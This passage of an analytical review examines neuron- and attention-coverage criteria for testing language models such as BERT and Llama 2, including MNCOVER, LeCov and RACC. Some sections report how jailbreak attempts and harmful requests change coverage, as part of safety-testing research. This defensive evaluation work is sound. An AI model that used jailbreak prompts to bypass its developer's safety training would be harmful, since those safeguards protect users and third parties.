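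The reply is less convincing when the failures have several causes. Ribeiro and colleagues used the template "I am a [group] [noun]" and found that BERT always predicted negative sentiment when the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and positive when it was Asian or straight. A developer could count this as one fault or as several. If the bias against each group is a separate fault, a filter that drops every sentence containing "atheist" hides one, however many failures about other groups it keeps. Sekhon and colleagues could have checked which groups were still represented after filtering, but they did not count distinct faults for this or any other transformation, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the discarded failures mattered.

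On QQP, BERT failed 5% of the tests that change the same location in both questions, but the filter removed every failing test at every threshold. A tester who saw only the filtered suite would have concluded that BERT had no problem with locations. The filter removed 96.60% of this suite, so if the suite had 200 tests, BERT failed ten of them and about seven remained after filtering. Seven tests drawn at random would also miss every failure about 70% of the time. The small sample may therefore explain the result, but selecting tests by coverage did not prevent it.

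A smaller suite also saves only a limited amount of work, because the tester has to run every test through the model to compute its coverage, and CheckList's rules can then mark each answer automatically. Filtering mainly helps if people must inspect the results by hand or if the tester will reuse the suite many times.

### Reaching coverage with fewer tests

The second experiment measured how many tests it takes to reach a given level of coverage. Sekhon and colleagues applied the same transformations as before to the training sentences, generating tens of thousands of tests for some transformations, and tracked RoBERTa's coverage as the number of tests grew. They compared the full sequence of tests with versions filtered at five thresholds, both in the original order and after shuffling.

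The paper contains two contradictory sets of results. In the main text, the average reduction in tests is 71.17% at a threshold of zero and falls to 2.83% at the strictest threshold. In the caption under the plots, it is 28.83% at zero and rises to 97.17%:

| Threshold in the text | Reduction in the main text | Reduction in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.17% | 28.83% |
| 0.0001 | 45.94% | 54.06% |
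| 0.001 | 28.52% | 71.48% |
| 0.01 | 11.33% | 88.67% |
| 0.1 | 2.83% | 97.17% |

Each pair of figures from the caption and the main text adds up to 100%. A stricter filter discards more tests, so only the caption's figures can be reductions, and the main text's figures must be the share of tests that the filter kept.

The thresholds also differ between the text and the plots. The plot legend lists 0, 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, each a hundredth of the corresponding value in the text. The two lists agree if the text gives percentages and the legend gives fractions. In that case, the strictest threshold requires a test to reach about 36,000 new bins in a model of BERT's size, which is difficult but possible for a sentence of ordinary length.

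This experiment is partly circular, because it filters tests by coverage and then scores the filtered suite by coverage. At a threshold of zero, the filter discards only tests that add no coverage, so the filtered suite must have the same coverage as the full one. The result is still useful as a measure of repetition, since 28.83% of the generated tests reached no new bin. Stricter thresholds also discard tests that would have added a little coverage, and those small amounts can add up over thousands of tests. The large reductions therefore lose some coverage. The 28.83% reduction, which loses none, is less than half of the 60% or more reported in the abstract, although the two experiments used different suites. Sekhon and colleagues did not measure failures here, so the experiment does not test whether reaching coverage sooner means finding faults sooner.

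### Comparing rounds of a benchmark

Coverage might also help researchers judge a benchmark before they know how well models will do on it. In the third experiment, Sekhon and colleagues used Dynabench, a project in which people write test items with a model in the loop, so that the benchmark gets harder as models improve. In its language inference task, a model judges whether one statement follows from another. The data came in three rounds of increasing difficulty, called A1, A2 and A3 here. The researchers tested RoBERTa-Large, a 24-layer model that had been trained on data from all three rounds.

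| Test set | MNCOVER |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.175 |
| A2 | 0.179 |
| A3 | 0.181 |
| A1 + A2 | 0.182 |
| A1 + A2 + A3 | 0.185 |

Coverage rises with each round, as expected if harder tests exercise more of the model. But it rises by only 0.006 from A1 to A3, and the paper gives no estimate of how much coverage would vary between random samples from the same round. The comparison also does not control for sentence length, which could explain the difference.

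Sekhon and colleagues take the rise from 0.175 to 0.185 as evidence that each round adds new kinds of test. Some rise was almost guaranteed, because adding tests can never lower coverage, and this one was small. Adding the first two rounds to A3 roughly tripled the number of tests but raised coverage by only 0.004, or about 2%. By this measure, the three rounds exercise largely the same parts of the model, even though they differ in difficulty. Either the difficulty comes from something other than new internal behaviour, or ten bins per unit are too coarse to detect that behaviour.

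The experiment did not compare coverage with failures. Reporting the model's failure rate for each round would have been a simple first check, though three rounds are too few to establish a correlation. Sekhon and colleagues attribute the low coverage scores to the model's large size, since 1,000 samples per round may leave parts of it unexplored. The mask also lowers the scores.

### Choosing extra training data

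The last experiment used coverage to choose new training examples for BERT. The method resembles DeepTest's greedy search. It takes a training sentence, applies two transformations from a list of 16, such as swapping letters or replacing a word with a synonym, and checks whether the new sentence increases coverage and remains similar to the original. If so, the method adds the new sentence to the training set. Otherwise it tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

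The search is supposed to store successful transformations and reuse them, but the printed algorithm moves to the next sentence after one success and clears its memory each time, so it never reuses any. It also compares each new sentence's coverage only with that of the original sentence, so it could accept many new sentences that resemble each other. The code that produced the results may differ, but the printed procedure amounts to random edits with a weak coverage check.

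Sekhon and colleagues then retrained BERT with the selected sentences and, for comparison, with the same number of randomly chosen ones:

| Dataset | Sentences or pairs added | No extra data | Random choice | MNCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,541 | 90.22% | 90.45% | 90.41% |
| QQP | 14,005 | 90.91% | 90.96% | 91.03% |

Adding training data slightly improved test accuracy, whether the data was chosen at random or by MNCOVER. Random choice scored 0.04 points higher than MNCOVER on SST-2, and MNCOVER scored 0.07 points higher on QQP. On a test set of 2,000 sentences, 0.04 points would be less than one sentence. Training on the same data can also produce slightly different models by chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Coverage-guided data did improve accuracy in these runs, as the paper claims it can, but random data improved it about as much without a coverage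 measure.

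## Coverage tests of language models since 2022

COVER becomes harder to compute as models grow, because it counts every attention weight and the number of weights rises with the square of the text's length. BERT-base has 2.36 million attention weights at 128 tokens. The smallest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers of 32 heads and accepts 4,096 tokens, so it has 32 × 32 × 4,096², or about 17 billion, weights at full length. About half of these are always zero, because Llama 2 writes from left to right and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The other 8.6 billion would need 86 billion bins at ten bins each. MNCOVER's pair mask would also grow, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens makes about a billion ordered pairs.

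Setting the bins is another problem, because k-multisection coverage needs the range of every unit on the training data. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) left this criterion out of its experiments because running all of a large model's training text through the model again would take too long. Storing internal values for just 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. A tester could estimate the ranges from a sample, but a small sample misses rare values, and COVER ignores any value outside the range.

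### One number per attention head

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, kept the bins but put far less into them. LeCov reduces each head's output vector to a single statistic $\kappa$: its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). It then divides the range of the statistic into $k$ sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. With $A$ for the set of heads and $\phi_a^t(x)$ for the output of head $a$ at step $t$ of the model's answer to prompt $x$, coverage is

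$$\frac{\sum_{a \in A} |\{S_i^a : \kappa(\phi_a^t(x)) \in S_i^a \text{ for at least one } x \text{ and } t\}|}{k \times |A|}$$

The smallest Llama 2 then has 1,024 attention units, however long the text is. But the statistic no longer records which word attended to which, or even the order of the numbers in the vector. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis.

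LeCov also has three criteria based on neurons and two based on the model's uncertainty about the next token. To test whether the criteria help find failures, Xie and colleagues ran a search over factual questions and over text openings that can lead to toxic continuations. The search took a prompt from a queue, changed it at random (by deleting a word, for example) and added the new prompt to the queue if it raised coverage. A failure was an untruthful or toxic response, as judged by another model. On average, 76% of tests caused a failure in Llama 2 7B and 49% in Vicuna, a chat model, compared with 57% and 43% for the baseline methods.

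The most informative baseline ran the same search but decided at random which prompts to keep. On one set of questions, this baseline caused failures in Llama 2 7B 60% of the time, compared with 86% for the best coverage criterion. This is better evidence for coverage than anything in the MNCOVER experiments, because the two searches differed only in how they chose which prompts to keep. But deleting or swapping words can change a question's meaning, so the stored answer may no longer be correct. Xie and colleagues also counted failures rather than distinct faults.

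The best criterion in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset was a version of DeepXplore's neuron coverage, which counts a neuron if it passes a threshold at any step of the answer. The attention statistics were therefore not the main reason for the success. When Xie and colleagues used coverage to rank existing tests instead, the best criterion varied with the model and dataset, so a tester would not know in advance which to use.

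### Ordinary prompts and jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak attempt is a prompt designed to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Zhou and colleagues treated the resulting behaviour as a fault and asked whether such prompts change coverage. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts, added 500 of another kind and measured the change in coverage on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the average changes in neuron coverage, some of them calculated from the figures for each model.

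| 500 prompts added | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary prompts | +3.16% | +0.93% |
| Plain harmful requests | +6.23% | +2.40% |
| Jailbreak attempts | +15.23% | +2.96% |

Jailbreak attempts raised coverage in the attention layers almost five times as much as paraphrases did. This somewhat supports Sekhon and colleagues' decision to look at attention, although Zhou and colleagues measured the attention layers' output, not the attention weights.

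It is less clear why coverage rose. The largest rise, 24.07%, was in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreak attempts stand out in such models because they often contain unusual templates and instructions. If so, coverage may have risen because the text was unfamiliar, not because the model's behaviour was faulty. Paraphrases are also a weak comparison because they are near-copies by design. The experiment did not include a suite with 500 additional ordinary prompts, which would have shown how much coverage rises with any new text.

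Zhou and colleagues then built a filter much like the one in the 2022 paper. It treated a test as redundant if the test raised coverage by less than the average paraphrase did. On three models, it distinguished 500 paraphrases from 500 jailbreak attempts with 84% to 91% accuracy. This is useful for removing repetition, but it is easier than separating passing from failing tests of the same kind, because paraphrases and jailbreak attempts differ in subject and form.

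Zhou and colleagues took the values at the last token of the prompt. As they included more tokens of the answer, the gap between jailbreak attempts and paraphrases shrank in the three larger models. COVER sums over all positions in the text, which could dilute a signal that is strongest at one of them.

### Counting only what matters for safety

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, share the idea behind MNCOVER's mask, which is to discard irrelevant values before counting. Their method finds the relevant values from examples. It runs 100 harmful requests through the model, records the internal vectors in the middle layers and uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which those vectors vary most. For a new prompt $x$ with internal vector $h(x)$, the activation of direction $v_j$ is

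$$f_j(x) = v_j^\top (h(x) - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average vector of the 100 examples. RACC's six criteria then count, for instance, how many directions the tests activate strongly, how many pairs of directions they activate together, and how many of ten intensity bins they reach in each direction. The last of these is k-multisection coverage with 64 units in place of billions.

Wei and colleagues compared the average of these six criteria with the average of five neuron-based ones. They started with a suite of harmful requests from one of two safety benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench, and added the same number of prompts of various kinds. These are the average changes in coverage over three models:

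| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron-based, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-based, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Reworded copies | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreak prompts | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

On average, the neuron-based criteria rose most when the added prompts were harmless ones, which are no use in a safety test. RACC hardly changed with these prompts. The increase varied widely among the neuron-based criteria. DeepXplore's neuron coverage barely rose because it was already at 99% or more before the additions, and much of the average increase came from criteria that track the most active neurons in each layer.

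RACC is less effective at recognising failures. When successful jailbreak prompts are fairly compared with an equal number of other harmful requests, the advantage is 6.87 points on ORBench but only 1.85 on SorryBench, and just 0.01 for Vicuna on SorryBench. RACC therefore mostly detects whether a prompt is about something harmful, and much less whether the model fails on it.

In a filtering experiment by Wei and colleagues, selecting tests by general neuron coverage did worse than random selection would have. They mixed valid harmful requests with an equal number of reworded copies and harmless prompts, then selected batches in order of how much coverage they added. At the halfway point on SorryBench, 70% of the prompts selected using RACC were valid, compared with 25.3% for the neuron-based criteria and about 50% expected from random selection.

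RACC depends on examples of the harms being tested for. When Wei and colleagues tested it on categories of harm missing from those examples, its average coverage was 25.10% lower than on the categories included. A suite that exposes an unforeseen kind of harm could therefore get a low score. MNCOVER's mask has less of this problem because it learns from the model's own predictions and needs no list of expected faults.

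### Errors compared with harmless edits

If failing tests raise coverage, the reason may be the errors or simply the new text. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the two more carefully than earlier work on language models. They made two edited versions of a set of 5,000 test inputs that a model classified correctly. In one, small changes to letters or words left the model's predictions unchanged. In the other, similar changes turned the inputs into adversarial examples. They then added each version separately to the original 5,000 and compared the gains in coverage. Both additions were the same size and came from the same inputs, so any difference should come mostly from the errors.

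They tested seven criteria on encoder models such as BERT, decoder models such as Llama 2, and T5, which has both parts. The gains for three of the settings, in percentage points, were:

| Model type | Ten bins per neuron: harmless / adversarial | 100 bins per neuron: harmless / adversarial | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75: harmless / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.2 / 0.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 2.4 / 2.6 |
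| Decoder | 0.4 / 0.5 | 3.8 / 4.2 | 1.9 / 4.1 |
| Encoder-decoder | 0.6 / 0.7 | 4.2 / 4.4 | 2.8 / 3.0 |

Overall, adversarial examples added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless edits. (The paper also gives 0.28%, and its rows average 0.23 points.) The difference is probably real, since with 100 bins it was statistically significant for all three types of model, but it is too small to be of much practical use. A tester who saw coverage rise by four points could not tell whether the new tests had exposed errors or just contained typos. If the successful attacks changed the text more than the harmless edits did, part of the difference could reflect the amount of change.

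It is uncertain how far this applies to MNCOVER, because Ren and colleagues defined neurons differently. They used the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, averaged over all tokens in the text. This gives BERT-base about 65,000 units, compared with 3.6 million in COVER. With so few units, 5,000 ordinary inputs had already covered around 99% of the bins at ten bins per unit, so errors could add almost no coverage. MNCOVER's scores on Dynabench, also with ten bins per unit, were below 19%.

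With averaging, a word that moves to another position no longer looks like new behaviour, as it does with COVER. But averaging can also hide a change in a single word. Two tokens with values of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two tokens with values of 0.5. If a model fails because it gives too little weight to "not", the average over a 20-word sentence may hardly change.

Ren and colleagues also left out attention weights and did not use an importance mask. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first study of traditional neuron coverage on transformer language models, but they do not cite the 2022 paper or Zhou and colleagues. For future work, they recommend criteria that use the queries, keys and values in the attention mechanism. Sekhon and colleagues had already tried one version of this four years earlier by using attention weights, which are calculated from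 queries and keys. None of the four studies described so far in this section included MNCOVER in its comparisons.

### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to generate tests. They started from 1,000 inputs and made 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They avoided LeCov's random word swaps because swaps can change a sentence's meaning. The baseline edited the original inputs at random. The guided versions also put an edited input back in the queue for further editing if it raised coverage.

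| Guidance | Adversarial examples in 10,000 inputs | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | none |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Values above or below the training range | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Values above the training range | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Editing guided by neuron coverage alone produced 15 more adversarial examples than random editing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combination produced 456 more, an increase of 29%. The two criteria that helped on their own both count values outside the training range, which COVER leaves out. Ren and colleagues did not try k-multisection coverage as a guide, so the experiment provides no direct evidence for or against the bins that MNCOVER uses.

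The increase may not come from coverage alone. The guided search edits inputs it has already edited, so the changes accumulate, and a heavily edited sentence is more likely to get a different answer. The combined version keeps an input if any of the three criteria rises, so it probably reuses the most. A baseline that kept edited inputs at random, like the one in LeCov, would have shown how much of the gain comes from reuse. The accumulated changes could also alter what a sentence means, so a different answer need not be a mistake.

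On translation and summarisation, editing guided by all three criteria lowered the models' BLEU scores by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random editing. BLEU measures how closely an output matches a reference text. The extra time rose to more than two hours.

### Diversity and the dispute over NLC

Coverage did much better at recognising varied suites. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original inputs with two suites, one of 5,000 inputs and one larger, both made by lightly editing a small subset of the originals many times over. They argued that a good measure of diversity should give the originals the highest score and the smaller suite of near-copies the lowest. The criteria produced this order in 44 of 56 cases by the paper's count, though its tables list only 55. Guessing would produce it one time in six. K-multisection coverage was right in 14 of 15 cases.

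This is the most encouraging result for filtering out near-copies, but the test is fairly easy. Comparing the texts directly would probably show that thousands of inputs came from the same few sentences.

A similar experiment compared 2,500 inputs from one category, 5,000 from the same category and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. The first increase is little evidence that coverage responds to new kinds of content, since doubling a suite normally raises coverage. The second is better evidence because the suite size stayed the same.

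Many of the errors in the first experiment came from a single family of criteria, neural coverage (NLC), which got the order right in only four of ten cases. NLC has no bins. For each layer with $m$ neurons, it measures how much the neurons' outputs vary together over the test suite:

$$\mathrm{NLC}_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

The total NLC is the sum over layers. NLC performed well against older criteria when Yuan and colleagues introduced it in 2023. But in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that it isn't a proper coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. If two more tests give +5 and −5, the variance drops to 62.5, even though the suite still includes the first two tests.

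Yuan and colleagues ignored any tests that lower the NLC score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5, but if +10 and −10 come first, it stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop.

COVER avoids these problems because a bin stays covered once a test has reached it, but the order of the tests still affects which ones the 2022 filter keeps.

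Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers evaluate coverage. Ren and colleagues' diversity experiment takes its expected order from the NLC study. Kim and colleagues dispute that this order is always correct, since a network can process edited copies quite differently even when they look alike to a person. They also reject the assumption that a suite of adversarial examples should have higher coverage than a suite of ordinary inputs. A suite of only unusual cases may find many faults while leaving most normal behaviour untested.

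That argument weakens some of the evidence against coverage, including the studies of image classifiers that correlated coverage with the share of adversarial inputs. But it also limits how testers can use coverage. If a suite with low coverage can find more faults than one with high coverage, a tester cannot use the score to choose between them. The tester can at most use it to find behaviour that neither suite has tested.

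### Covering the inputs instead

If coverage mainly reflects how varied the tests are, a tester could measure variety in the inputs directly. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa did this with input distribution coverage, a black-box method. According to Kim and colleagues, it uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs into a short list of features. The method then counts how many combinations of feature values the tests include. Kim and colleagues say it correlates strongly with fault detection and complements white-box measures.

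In the sentiment example, such features might include a review's length, its subject and whether it contains a negation. A tester could then find that a suite has many negated sentences about food but none about flights. This requires no access to the model, which matters for commercial models whose internal values are not public. However, the score is the same for every model, so it cannot show that two sentences are redundant for one model but not for another.
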